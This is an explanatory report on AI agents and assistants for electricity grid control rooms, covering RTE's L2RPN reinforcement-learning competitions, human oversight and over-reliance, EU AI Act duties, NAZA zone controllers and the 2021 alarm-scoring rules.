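# AI in electricity grid control rooms: agents that assist operators and agents that act alone

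## How a grid control room works and what an AI agent could do in it

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the substations where local distribution networks take over. The company responsible for the grid is called a transmission system operator (TSO), such as RTE in France or TenneT in the Netherlands. In each TSO's control room, operators, also called dispatchers, monitor the grid day and night and decide when to intervene. Since 2019, researchers have trained AI agents to do part of this work on simulated grids, and some TSOs have tried out programs that suggest actions to their operators. How much such a program should do by itself is an open question that depends on what the work consists of.

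### From the day before to the next few minutes

*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) describes three things that operators keep within limits. The first is the load on each line. Current heats the metal, and a line that carries too much for too long sags, so electricity may jump from it to the ground. The second is voltage, which has to stay within about 10% of its nominal value. The third is the balance between generation and consumption, which have to match at every moment. The grid's frequency, 50 hertz in Europe, shows whether they do.

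Machines already handle the fastest parts of grid control. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers. When a power station fails, the energy stored in spinning generators immediately slows the drop in frequency, turbine governors respond within seconds, and automatic generation control restores the frequency over tens of seconds to minutes. Protection equipment disconnects faulty lines within milliseconds. Operators deal with slower problems, above all congestion, where a line would have to carry more power than its limit allows.

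Their planning starts the day before. In Europe the electricity market determines which plants will run, without accounting for the limits of the lines inside a price zone. Germany and Luxembourg share one zone, so wind farms in the north can sell power to the south and west even when the lines between can't carry it. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes how planners at the transmission system operator (TSO) then forecast the next day's flows and find the lines that would overload. They first look for switching actions that would help, because these cost almost nothing, and then pay power plants to change their output to relieve the remaining congestion. At the two TSOs in the study, people still search for switching actions by hand. This takes about 45 minutes in Germany, and Belgian operators aim for less than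 30. Congestion management in Germany cost €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024.

On the day itself, operators work with forecasts in five-minute steps over the next few hours. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes how operators test possible actions manually in a simulation tool and choose mainly by experience. Opening a switch is quick, but a power station can take hours to start, so an operator sometimes has to order the start before knowing whether the problem will occur.

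### How one lost line becomes a blackout

Electricity spreads over all available paths, with more flowing where the resistance is lower, so nobody can send it down a chosen line. When a line goes out of service, the power it carried moves to the others.

Suppose three identical lines together carry 240 megawatts (MW) from a windy region to a city. Each line carries 80 MW and has a limit of 100 MW. A storm then takes out one of them, and the other two now carry 120 MW each, 20% above the limit. A line takes time to heat up, so the operator has some minutes to react. If the load does not fall in time, protection equipment disconnects one of the two. The last line then has to carry all 240 MW, and it disconnects as well. The city loses power through this cascade of disconnections, although the storm damaged only one line.

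The N-1 security rule is meant to prevent this. It requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. The three lines broke this rule from the start, even though none of them was overloaded. Together they can securely carry at most 200 MW, because if one fails, the other two can carry only 100 MW each. An operator who sees the problem in time can have plants in the windy region produce 40 MW less and plants near the city produce 40 MW more.

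*Opponent Modeling*, part of the documentation for the simulation platform Grid2Op, describes a looser version of the rule, which also counts a grid as secure if, for every possible loss, some quick corrective action would bring it back within limits. This lets the operator wait and save money, but only if the corrective action takes effect before the next line disconnects.

### Cheap actions, and too many of them

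Operators prevent or relieve overloads with remedial actions, which Kelly and colleagues rank by cost. Topological actions are the cheapest. They reroute power by changing how lines and substations are connected. An operator can switch a line in or out, or split a substation. A substation's lines, generators and loads attach to metal bars called busbars, and dividing them between two separate busbars turns one junction into two. Redispatch, a paid change to the planned output of power plants, comes next. A related measure is curtailment, an order to a wind or solar park to produce less than the weather would allow. Cutting off customers comes last.

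Removing a line can, surprisingly, lower the cost of supplying power. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) gives an example with three substations, each linked to the other two by lines that are identical except in capacity. The line from substation 1 to substation 3 can carry 100 MW, and the others can carry 200 MW. A cheap plant at substation 1 produces at $50 per megawatt-hour, an expensive one at substation 2 produces at $100, and customers at substation 3 need 200 MW. Two thirds of the cheap plant's power takes the direct line from 1 to 3, and the rest goes through substation 2. A third of the expensive plant's power also uses the direct line, which it reaches through substation 1. With both plants producing 100 MW, the direct line is full and the power costs $15,000 an hour. If the operator disconnects that line, the cheap plant can supply all 200 MW through substation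 2, for $10,000 an hour.

The saving leaves the customers dependent on one line, so the solution is not N-1 secure. The original arrangement was not either, because losing the line from 2 to 3 would have pushed 200 MW onto the weak line. The conflict also arises more generally, as Westerbeck and colleagues note that many switching actions at once reduce redispatch but move the grid away from the fully meshed state that operators understand well.

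The grid also has too many possible arrangements for an operator to check in the half hour available. A substation with two busbars and ten connected elements allows 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, arrangements, including useless ones. Two such substations allow 262,144 combinations. For a standard test grid with only 14 substations, Han and colleagues cite a count of 3.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> possible topologies, of which 3.3 × 10<sup>5</sup> remain under N-1 constraints. On the larger of their two real grids, Westerbeck and colleagues allowed no more than three substation changes and two line disconnections and still arrived at about 10<sup>19</sup> candidates. Their software evaluates tens of thousands of candidates per second on graphics processors. At 50,000 per second, a complete search would take over six million years.

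Operators therefore fall back on the few dozen actions they know, while programs search more widely but never completely. The program by Westerbeck and colleagues evolves a varied set of good candidates, checks the best with a more exact simulation and delivers them within 15 minutes. Planners at two European TSOs are evaluating it. The program uses no machine learning, which a useful assistant does not necessarily need.

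### What a learned agent sees, does and is rewarded for

Most research on agents that could run a grid uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In 2019, RTE launched a series of competitions for these agents called "Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN). Most of the competitions used Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator, because nobody can let an untrained agent make mistakes on a real grid.

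van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, set out how this works. Time advances in steps, usually of five minutes. At each step *t* the agent observes the state *s<sub>t</sub>* of the grid: which elements are connected, what every plant produces and every load consumes, and how heavily each line is loaded. The loading is the ratio of the flow to the line's limit, written ρ; in the example above it went from 0.8 to 1.2 and then to 2.4. The agent then picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. It can split or rejoin a substation, switch a line, change the output of plants, use batteries where there are any, or do nothing. The simulator computes the new flows and returns a reward *r*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*). Training adjusts the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, so as to maximise the expected discounted sum

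$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An episode is one run through a stretch of simulated time. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses the 2020 competition, in which an episode lasted a week, or 2,016 steps. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically, as in reality, and the episode ends early if any customer loses supply. By default, the agent may change at most one substation and one line per step, and must then wait before changing them again. Even with these limits, an agent running a grid of 36 substations can choose from 66,810 substation actions at each step.

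Participants could choose their own reward for training their agents. The organisers ranked the agents by a separate score, based on operating cost: −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching the result of doing nothing, 80 for completing the week, and up to 100 for completing it at lower cost. The best agent on the track that tested robustness averaged 59.26 over 24 weeks, so it must have failed to complete at least one of them.

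Few of these agents rely on learning alone. Most do nothing until a line's loading passes a threshold, often between 0.9 and 1.0, and follow fixed rules for simple jobs such as reconnecting a line. Grid2Op also lets an agent simulate an action before taking it, much as an operator would, and all the top-ten teams on both tracks in 2020 used this feature. The neural network then mainly narrows tens of thousands of actions down to a handful worth simulating. Such an agent could become a recommender with little change, by showing that handful to an operator instead of acting on its own.

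Under Grid2Op's basic rules, lines seldom fail without notice, so an agent has little reason to maintain N-1 security. RTE's researchers therefore added an opponent, a second program that disconnects lines. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) explains that an agent that has to cope with untimely disconnections should learn to keep the grid robust against them. A budget limits the opponent's attacks, because it could otherwise always win by disconnecting every line to a town. In the 2020 robustness track, the opponent could attack one of ten lines at most once a day, putting it out of service for four hours.

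Training against an opponent seems to help. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a case in which an agent without such training lost one critical line, the trouble spread to several others within six steps, and a blackout soon followed. After training against a learned opponent, the agent got through all ten test episodes without a blackout, while every other model had at least one, though ten episodes is a small sample. Surviving this opponent also proves less than N-1 security would, because the opponent attacks only one line a day, while N-1 security covers every line at every moment. The results also come from a simulator, Grid2Op, that has not been tested in production, according to its documentation.

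### From advice to action

The same search method or trained network can be used in very different working arrangements, distinguished by what happens when the operator does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Nothing happens | A co-pilot that answers an operator's question |
| Recommendation needing approval | The grid stays as it is | A recommender that ranks switching actions |
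| Action unless vetoed | The program acts when the time to object runs out | An agent with a delay before each action |
| Action without approval | The program acts at once | An L2RPN agent in the simulator |

Recommenders and co-pilots are assistants. They inform, warn or propose actions, and the operator decides. "Co-pilot" usually means a conversational assistant built on a language model. It can move from the first row of the table to the second as soon as it proposes actions unasked. The last two rows describe autonomous agents. They can also warn the operator by calling for help, and the L2RPN competitions of 2021 and 2023 scored agents on this ability.

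Marot and colleagues compare their proposed assistant with the grades of automation used for trains, which run from manual driving to unattended operation. They put it closest to the semi-automatic grade, but object that such scales leave out how person and machine exchange information. Requiring approval may also provide little oversight in practice, because an operator with two minutes and nine proposals may approve them without much thought. A system in the second row of the table would then operate much like one in the fourth.

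### What goes wrong between people and automation

Control rooms have grown by adding screens and alarms, and operators now face dozens of screens with little indication of what to do first. Losing one line can set off alarms on all its neighbours, making the one message that matters easy to miss. An assistant that adds its own warnings can make this overload worse.

Over-reliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong. Marot and colleagues fear that persuasive recommendations could gradually lead staff to stop working problems out themselves and lose their knowledge of their part of the grid. They warn that the results could be catastrophic when the system fails. Under-reliance means ignoring sound advice, perhaps because earlier advice was bad or because the operator cannot see the reasons for it. This is one argument for recommendations that operators can audit. *Interpretable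 Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) treats that need as a separate challenge from making agents effective. Under-reliance is probably harder to detect, because it causes no blackout and shows up only as redispatch that the TSO did not need to pay for.

The oldest of these worries is about the person who only supervises. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers typically automate what they can and leave the abnormal situations to a person. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the first irony, that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. But automation has taken over the easy cases that kept the operator in practice. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies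 of Automation* (2020) adds that unused skills deteriorate and that switching from monitoring to controlling takes time.

Such a handover is difficult on a grid because an autonomous agent might deal with routine congestion for months and then reach its limits on the worst day of the year, with two lines out and several substations split in ways that no one in the room chose. The operator would first have to work out why the grid looks as it does, in the few minutes before the next line disconnects. An assistant reduces this danger because an operator has to approve each change, but some danger remains if operators approve changes without checking them. Marot and colleagues want operators to keep solving problems by hand as regular training, which takes up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

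## Why RTE moved from autonomous agents to an assistant

The people at RTE who proposed an assistant for operators also ran the competitions for autonomous agents. Kelly and colleagues list Antoine Marot and Benjamin Donnot among the organisers of the 2020 contests. Both also wrote *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, which first appeared that year and was later revised. The competitions went on until 2023, so RTE kept researching agents that act alone. But its researchers changed their view of what AI should do in a control room, more because of things the agents' scores did not measure than because of the scores themselves.

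### What the agents could do alone

The 2019 competition used a small grid with 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators, where agents could only switch lines and split substations. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the winning team used double deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates each action's eventual reward and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The network first learned to imitate example decisions, so it did not start from random ones. The loading threshold below which agents do nothing also dates from this competition, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), and all later L2RPN entries adopted it. The threshold prevents needless switching, but an agent that waits for loading to reach it deals with overloads only as they arise, too late for remedies that take hours to prepare.

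The grids of 2020 were harder to run. The robustness track had 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators, plus the opponent that attacked lines. The best agent averaged 59.26 points over 24 weeks, so it must have failed in at least three of them. Completed weeks scored at least 80 points and failed weeks no less than −100, so an agent with only two failures would have averaged at least 65. The true number of failures was probably higher. If the agent's failed weeks scored around zero, the score for doing nothing, it failed in seven to nine.

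Cutting customers off in even one week out of eight would be unacceptable on a real grid, although the opponent's attacks made the test harsher than normal operation.

A good shortlist of actions and a simulator were apparently enough to compete with most of the trained agents. Van der Sar and colleagues report that a simple expert system came second on the adaptability track, which had a larger grid of 118 substations. It simulated actions from a list of 200 topological changes to find one that worked. The team that came third on both tracks did use a trained network, but on the robustness track it added a fixed rule that returned the grid to its original topology whenever the situation was safe.

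The organisers still found the results encouraging, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, though *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) described research on this kind of real-time grid control as "in its infancy". Marot and colleagues wrote that a fully autonomous grid, though perhaps tempting, "falls short" for such a large and critical system, because operating one requires coordination, responsibility, accountability and explainability, which only people can reasonably provide today.

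The competitions tested none of these, so even a perfect score would not have resolved the objection. Each agent controlled the whole simulated grid, had no colleagues or neighbouring TSOs to consult, and did not have to explain afterwards why it had split a substation.

### The assistant that RTE proposed

Marot and colleagues want an assistant to make operators more efficient while still developing their skills. They decide what the person and the machine should each do using a theory from psychology that divides human thinking into two systems. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and constantly suggests what to do next. System 2 is slow, reasons explicitly and makes the final decision. New operators depend heavily on System 2, so they may take too long over an unfamiliar case and miss new information while they concentrate. Experienced operators have a well-trained System 1 and decide quickly,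 but they can become overconfident and overlook signs that a case is unusual.

In this account, neural networks resemble System 1. They learn from far more past data than a person can remember and quickly suggest actions, but they do not reason about causes. The machine would therefore strengthen the operator's intuition, and the operator would keep doing System 2's work, deliberating and deciding. The comparison comes from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It suits the networks of 2020 better than the AI systems of 2026, which can work through long problems step by step. It also fit the grid agents imperfectly, since the best of them simulated their actions before choosing.

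The theory also helps explain why approval can become a formality. Marot and colleagues write that in usual situations, System 2 "just lazily accepts" what System 1 proposes. Operators may accept a program's proposals just as readily.

RTE's researchers propose to relieve crowded control rooms with hypervision, an interface organised around the operator's tasks and decisions. Ordinary supervision shows everything and leaves the operator to connect and rank it. They estimate that this works with up to about ten applications and becomes impractical beyond that. A hypervision system would combine the information from all the applications into a list of tasks. Each task would show the problem, its priority, the time left to solve it, the background, the people involved, and the available actions with their expected effects. It would also record the operator's decision. Operators could create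 tasks, reorder them, set one aside to work on another, or pass one to a colleague. The researchers point to Operator Fabric, an open-source program, as an existing basis for such an interface.

A morning in a control room illustrates the difficulty. At 7:00 the forecasts show two possible incidents. One could occur in area 2 around 8:30. Only one preventive action would help, and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to take it. The other could occur in area 1 around 9:00 and overload some lines, but three corrective actions would still be available afterwards. The action in area 2 seems more urgent, although the forecast may be wrong. In area 1 waiting is better, because a new simulation at 8:00 may show that the problem has disappeared. The preventive action in area 2 might also weaken area 1, or a colleague might have scheduled an outage that the simulation does not yet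 include.

Marot and colleagues chose this case to show that even a simple morning involves trade-offs between cost, practicality and safety, and they offer no solution to it. At 7:00, hypervision could show the operator which decision cannot wait by presenting it as a task with a deadline. An alarm would appear only once a line was overloaded, when it would be too late for the preventive action in area 2.

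The second main element is two-way interaction. Older expert systems either asked a fixed series of questions or waited for a command. Marot and colleagues want either side to be able to start an exchange, so that the assistant can ask what the operator means and the operator can correct it. They cite Clippy, the animated helper in Microsoft Office, to show that an assistant can become a nuisance if it interrupts at the wrong moment.

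From a set of guidelines for consumer products they derive what a grid assistant has to do:

- It should offer information when it is useful, for example as soon as maintenance on a line has ended and an operator could reconnect it to make the grid more robust.
- It should admit doubt and give the likely cause, such as a poor wind forecast or an imperfect simulator.
- It should be easy to call up and dismiss, and become briefer when the situation is tense.
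- It should learn from corrections and adapt to operators who run many simulations as well as to those who rely on experience.
- It should report how the grid developed after an action, because operators seldom get this feedback today and could learn faster with it.

RTE's researchers developed the item on doubt furthest in the competitions, where from 2021 agents earned points for warning that they might fail. The item on feedback is probably the best defence against lost skills, since operators learn something from it with every decision they make, and it doesn't need a trained agent.

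Marot and colleagues knew of no standard way to test an assistant and suggested developing one step by step. Operators would begin with time-consuming routine tasks that add little value, so they could come to trust the assistant at low risk, and then move to harder ones. Researchers would compare the assistant with a simpler tool for exploring the data interactively and with a program that searches for a solution without any interaction. They would measure how well people perform the task, what they have learned by the end, and how usable they find the system. The same tests could reveal over-reliance and loss of skill. Since TSOs can rarely share real data, the scenarios would have to be synthetic but realistic.

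These comparisons matter because an assistant can improve on a crowded control room without adding anything that a better display wouldn't. The proposal contains no such test and no complete assistant. Its goals are for operators to use at least twice as much of the grid's flexibility and for operating costs, which might otherwise double, to rise by only a few per cent. It includes no calculation for either figure.

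### The case for keeping the operator in charge

One common argument for an assistant is that operators can handle rare events better than an agent can. An agent learns from its simulator, where the 2020 opponent attacked only ten of the 59 lines. Losing any other line, or two at once, would be new to it. It may be new to the operator too, but an operator can reason from the physics of the grid and telephone a neighbouring control room. This helps only if the operator is in practice and recognises the case as unusual, and Marot and colleagues describe how both novices and experts can fail at that. The argument therefore gives more support to an agent that warns early when it cannot handle a situation than to an arrangement in which the operator approves hundreds of routine actions and has to spot the one that matters.

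A second argument is that operators know things the model does not contain, such as the unrecorded outage in the morning example. Much of this gap is missing data, and it will shrink as TSOs digitise their work. Hypervision would itself collect such information, and once an operator has told the system that a line is under maintenance, an autonomous agent could use that fact just as well as an assistant could. But operators will still know things that nobody thought to record. To contribute that knowledge, they have to see the assumptions behind a recommendation, because "split this substation" does not show that the program calculated it with a certain line in service.

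Accountability is harder to delegate. In its plan for the French grid, RTE (2025) describes itself as the only body with the authority to restore the national balance in real time, if necessary through emergency measures. When RTE cuts power to a town, someone has to explain why. Yet TSOs already answer for protection equipment that disconnects lines without anyone's approval, because engineers chose the settings, know what the equipment will do and can examine it afterwards. Accountability therefore requires people to set an automatic system's limits and be able to explain its behaviour, but not to approve each action. Explaining the behaviour of a large neural network is difficult. An operator who has only seconds to approve a proposal may even be blamed for a decision that was hardly theirs.

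### What EU law requires

Legal duties under the EU's AI Act cannot have been the original reason for the assistant, because the European Commission proposed the regulation only in 2021 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). But they will shape what TSOs can use from now on. The Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply.

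In July 2026, a European Union amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The term now covers a component intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation or automation are excluded unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

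The high-risk class would therefore probably include a program meant to prevent dangerous overloads, but not one that only looks for cheaper redispatch. Many tools for topological actions do both. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability. They exclude a system that forecasts demand, as long as other systems handle the safety functions. The draft is non-binding and predates the July amendment, so the final version may classify systems differently. It also limits the class to companies that a member state has designated as critical entities, which a national TSO is likely to be.

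A system can still be high-risk when an operator makes the decision. The anomaly detector in the Commission's example only supports decisions, and the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that human involvement does not rule out a high-risk classification under the draft. The Act exempts systems that merely prepare an assessment, but the Commission interprets this exemption as excluding systems that produce a specific recommendation. An assistant that ranks remedial actions could therefore be subject to the same legal requirements as an agent that carries them out.

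Article 14 of the Act, which the amendment left unchanged, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Oversight measures should match the risk, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy.

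Article 14 does not require operators to approve every action. For remote biometric identification, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it contains no such rule for electricity. A TSO could therefore comply while using an autonomous agent, provided operators understand the agent and can interrupt it. Using an assistant could still breach the rules if nobody has time to assess its recommendations.

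The amendment postponed the start of the duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use on that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

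### Zone controllers that act without approval

Approval takes time, and RTE expects its operators to have more decisions to make. In 2024 it redispatched almost 2 terawatt-hours (TWh) to keep flows within limits, which cost about €150 million. For 2035, it plans for up to 8 TWh a year and around €500 million. Germany redispatched 24 to 32 TWh a year between 2020 and 2023, but countries that redispatch a lot mainly use gas and coal plants. France has few of these and will have to use wind and solar parks, which are smaller and more numerous.

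RTE has chosen to accept more congestion on the lower-voltage part of its grid. A wind farm reaches its full output only occasionally, so a line built for that output would have unused capacity most of the time. For about five years, RTE has built less grid capacity than full output would require, or built it later, and has paid producers to reduce their output in the few hours when a line would otherwise overload. *Rapport Indicateurs smartgrids 2025* (2025), a report by the French energy regulator CRE, includes RTE's estimate that between 2021 and 2024 the policy made room for 18 gigawatts of new capacity and saved about €1.8 billion of investment, while the curtailment cost around €15 million a year.

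The policy works only if someone or something reduces the output in time. RTE uses automatic controllers called NAZA, from the French for "new adaptive zone automata", which do this without an operator's approval. According to Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, each controller manages an area of about ten substations on the 63 and 90 kilovolt network and acts within seconds. The control room sits above the controllers and has a view of the whole grid and the forecasts. It takes preventive action and gives each controller its set-points, the target values it must follow. Protection equipment sits below the controllers as a last resort.

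The controllers use model predictive control (MPC), a method of repeated planning. At each step, an MPC controller measures the flows and uses a model of its zone to predict them a few steps ahead. It then calculates the cheapest series of orders that keeps every line within its limit. It carries out only the first order, measures the flows again and makes a new plan. In a simplified form, it solves

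$$\min_{u}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\sum_{i} c_i\,|u_{i,k}|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |f_{\ell,k}|\le F_\ell\quad\text{for } k=1,\dots,N,$$

where the predicted flows follow from

$$f_{\ell,k+1}=f_{\ell,k}+\sum_i S_{\ell i}\,u_{i,k-d_i}.$$

Here *u<sub>i,k</sub>* is the change in output that the controller orders from plant or battery *i* at step *k*, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is its cost per megawatt. The flow on line *ℓ* is *f<sub>ℓ,k</sub>*, and *F<sub>ℓ</sub>* is that line's limit. *S<sub>ℓi</sub>* is the change in the flow on line *ℓ* for each extra megawatt from *i*, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of steps that *i* takes to respond.

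*Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (2018) presents a model predictive controller that combines fast batteries with slower curtailment. It plans ahead to account for the delays before its orders take effect. Suppose a wind park sends 110 MW down a line with a limit of 100 MW and needs half a minute to reduce its output. The controller orders a 10 MW reduction and has a battery absorb the excess until the park's output falls. If the wind drops by itself, the controller detects this at the next measurement and cancels the rest of the plan. A person could hardly make such corrections every few seconds, and having to approve each one would remove the benefit of automating them.

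RTE increased its number of NAZA controllers from 3 at the end of 2022 to 15 at the end of 2024, according to CRE. CRE set targets of 10 new controllers a year in 2025 and 2026 and 15 a year in 2027 and 2028. Meeting them would bring the total to 35 by the end of 2026 and 65 by the end of 2028.

RTE argued against a fully autonomous grid, but it lets programs act alone on parts of the grid.

| | NAZA zone controller | L2RPN agent of 2020 |
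|---|---|---|
| Area | About ten substations | A whole grid of 36 or 118 substations |
| Typical action | Reduces wind and solar output | Splits substations, switches lines, changes plant output |
| How it chooses | Optimises with an explicit model and limits | Usually a trained network, often combined with rules and simulation |
| Role of the control room | Provides the set-points | None |
| If it fails | Protection equipment acts as a last resort | The simulated week ends |

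RTE has not published a comparison of the two, so any explanation of why it accepted one and not the other is an inference. The most important difference seems to be the consequences of a mistake. A controller that reduces output too much wastes some wind power, for which RTE compensates the producer. An agent that splits the wrong substation can overload lines far away and start a cascade. The limits in an MPC controller are also written down, so an engineer can check which limit led to an order. An engineer can test a trained network on many cases but cannot tell by inspecting it what it will do in the next one.

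RTE could also justify NAZA's controllers financially by comparing their cost with that of the lines it would otherwise have had to build, whereas the only evidence of the agents' value was a score in a simulator. Grid companies were already used to automatic action from fixed schemes, which carry out a set response when a particular event occurs. NAZA extends that practice with a controller that measures the effect of its orders and adjusts them.

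Only one of these differences, the difficulty of interpreting a neural network's decisions, is specific to machine learning. A learned controller could work in a single zone, with a small set of harmless actions and a separate program that blocks any order beyond the limits. It would then have most of what made NAZA acceptable, though it would also have to perform better than MPC to justify its use. An optimiser with no learned parts would face much the same objections as the L2RPN agents if RTE gave it control of the whole French grid and removed the set-points.

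Bounded controllers have their own weaknesses. Most onshore wind and solar parks are connected to distribution networks, so RTE has to coordinate its curtailment with the companies that run those networks. CRE gave RTE and Enedis, the largest of these companies, until 1 January 2026 to make NAZA compatible with Enedis's own curtailment scheme. A controller can also run out of parks to curtail. Solar power on Enedis's low-voltage network, most of which nobody can yet turn down remotely, grew from 5.5 gigawatts in 2021 to 11.5 in 2024, and CRE warns that in some places the controllable parks are no longer enough to relieve the congestion. Operators then have to solve the problem themselves, with the easiest remedy already used up.

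## The 2021 competition: alarms and a limited attention budget

In 2021, RTE's researchers built a competition around one part of their proposal for an assistant, that a program should signal when it is uncertain. The agents still ran a simulated grid by themselves, as in 2020, but their scores also depended on whether they warned a hypothetical operator before they failed.

*Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (Marot, 2022) explains why RTE added the warnings. Agents had improved between competitions but were still far from perfect, so nobody would deploy them to act alone and operators would not trust them. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) argues that operators could trust even an imperfect agent if they knew when to take over from it. Warnings would also spare operators from watching the agent constantly,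 which people may be physiologically unable to do.

The competition, "L2RPN with trust", attracted 100 participants. CodaLab's *L2RPN ICAPS 2021* (2021), the official competition page, lists a $13,000 reward and a timetable that let teams try out their agents from July. In October the organisers tested each team's last working submission once, on 24 weeks of data they had kept private.

### From a theory of trust to a set of rules

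Marot and colleagues write that people trust an agent if they believe it will act in their best interest and accept being vulnerable to what it does. They divide trust into credibility, reliability and intimacy, following the "Trust Equation" of Charles Green, co-author of *The Trusted Advisor*. An agent gains credibility by being open about its proposals and explaining them. It is reliable if it acts consistently in similar situations and knows the limits of its abilities. Intimacy is the quality of the relationship over time. It grows when the agent contacts the operator at the right moments, and every misunderstanding weakens it.

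The organisers needed criteria that a computer could score. For credibility, an agent had to say when and where trouble was coming, so they divided the grid into three regions and required each alarm to name the affected region. For reliability, they scored how well the agent ran the grid and whether it warned before failing. For intimacy, they gave the imaginary operator an attention budget that fell with each alarm.

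Marot and colleagues chose to have the agent actively warn the operator, as an automated car does when its driver needs to take over. In the alternative, which they call the passive approach, the agent would attach a confidence figure to every action and leave the operator to react. They chose the active warning because the same information may affect trust differently depending on how the operator receives it.

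The organisers introduced the budget because they saw danger in both too many alarms and too few. Frequent alarms tire the operator, but if the agent rarely raises one, the operator loses track of events and is unprepared for a sudden handover. A limited budget should make the agent reserve its alarms for the situations where they are most needed.

The grid and the opponent came from the 2020 robustness track, but the organisers made the opponent harder to predict so that agents could not simply learn its attack pattern. It attacked at random times, about once a day on average, and kept a line out of service for two to eight hours. It was more likely to attack heavily loaded lines. But it still attacked only one line at a time, from the same list of ten, because the organisers feared that harsher attacks would make the competition unrealistic and discourage participants.

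### How the attention budget works

The budget at step *t* is a number *α<sub>t</sub>*. It changes by a simple rule:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\alpha_t-1 & \text{if the agent raises an alarm,}\\ \min(\alpha_t+\mu,\;3) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each alarm uses 1 unit of the budget, and the agent can raise one only if at least that much is left. The budget recovers at a rate *μ* of 1.5 units a day, or about 0.005 for each five-minute step, up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget can therefore raise three alarms in quick succession, but then has to wait 16 hours for the next.

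These numbers are assumptions, and Marot and colleagues cite no measurements of operators' attention to support them. The budget also simplifies their theory, in which a relevant warning strengthens the operator's relationship with the agent, an irrelevant one weakens it, and a failure without warning seriously damages it. In the simulator, every alarm uses 1 unit of the attention budget, whether or not it is useful and whether it comes on a quiet night or in a storm. An agent's past accuracy doesn't affect its budget.

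### The score for a failed week

When an agent blacked out the grid, the organisers checked whether it had raised an alarm at a useful time. They considered 35 minutes before the blackout ideal because that gave the operator time for a more complex study and an informed decision. Alarms in the last 10 minutes came too late for any study, and alarms more than an hour ahead were not selective enough to count. Only the best valid alarm counted, and an agent that had raised none scored −200 for the week.

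For a valid alarm, Marot and colleagues print a formula that is equivalent to

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{|35-m|}{25}\right)F,$$

where *m* is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout. The factor *F* is 1 if the alarm named the right region and 0.67 if it did not.

The published results do not fit this formula. In one December week, the winning agent, xd_silly, blacked out the grid at step 710, on the third day. Its best alarm came nine steps (45 minutes) earlier, 10 minutes from the ideal. For an alarm that names the wrong region, the formula gives 100 × (1 − 10/25) × 0.67, or about 40 points, but the organisers reported 56.

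The program code explains the difference. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, the part of Grid2Op that rewards alarms, squares the deviation from the ideal time:

$$S=100\left(1-\left(\frac{35-m}{25}\right)^{2}\right)F.$$

For the December week this gives 100 × (1 − 0.16) × 2/3, which is exactly 56. The scores of all nine valid alarms by the two best agents fit the squared formula, and seven of them do not fit the linear one. The other two alarms came exactly 35 minutes ahead, where both formulas give the same score.

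The organisers must have changed some of the code's default settings. By default, naming the wrong region in an alarm halves the score, which would have given 42 points in December, and a missing alarm loses the equivalent of 100 points instead of 200. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores*, the script that calculates the competition score, takes its alarm score from a separate component, so the competition evidently used the squared curve with its own penalties.

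The squared version is more forgiving of small errors in timing, as the scores for an alarm that names the right region show:

| Alarm raised before the blackout | Printed formula | Squared formula |
|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 100 | 100 |
| 30 or 40 minutes | 80 | 96 |
| 25 or 45 minutes | 60 | 84 |
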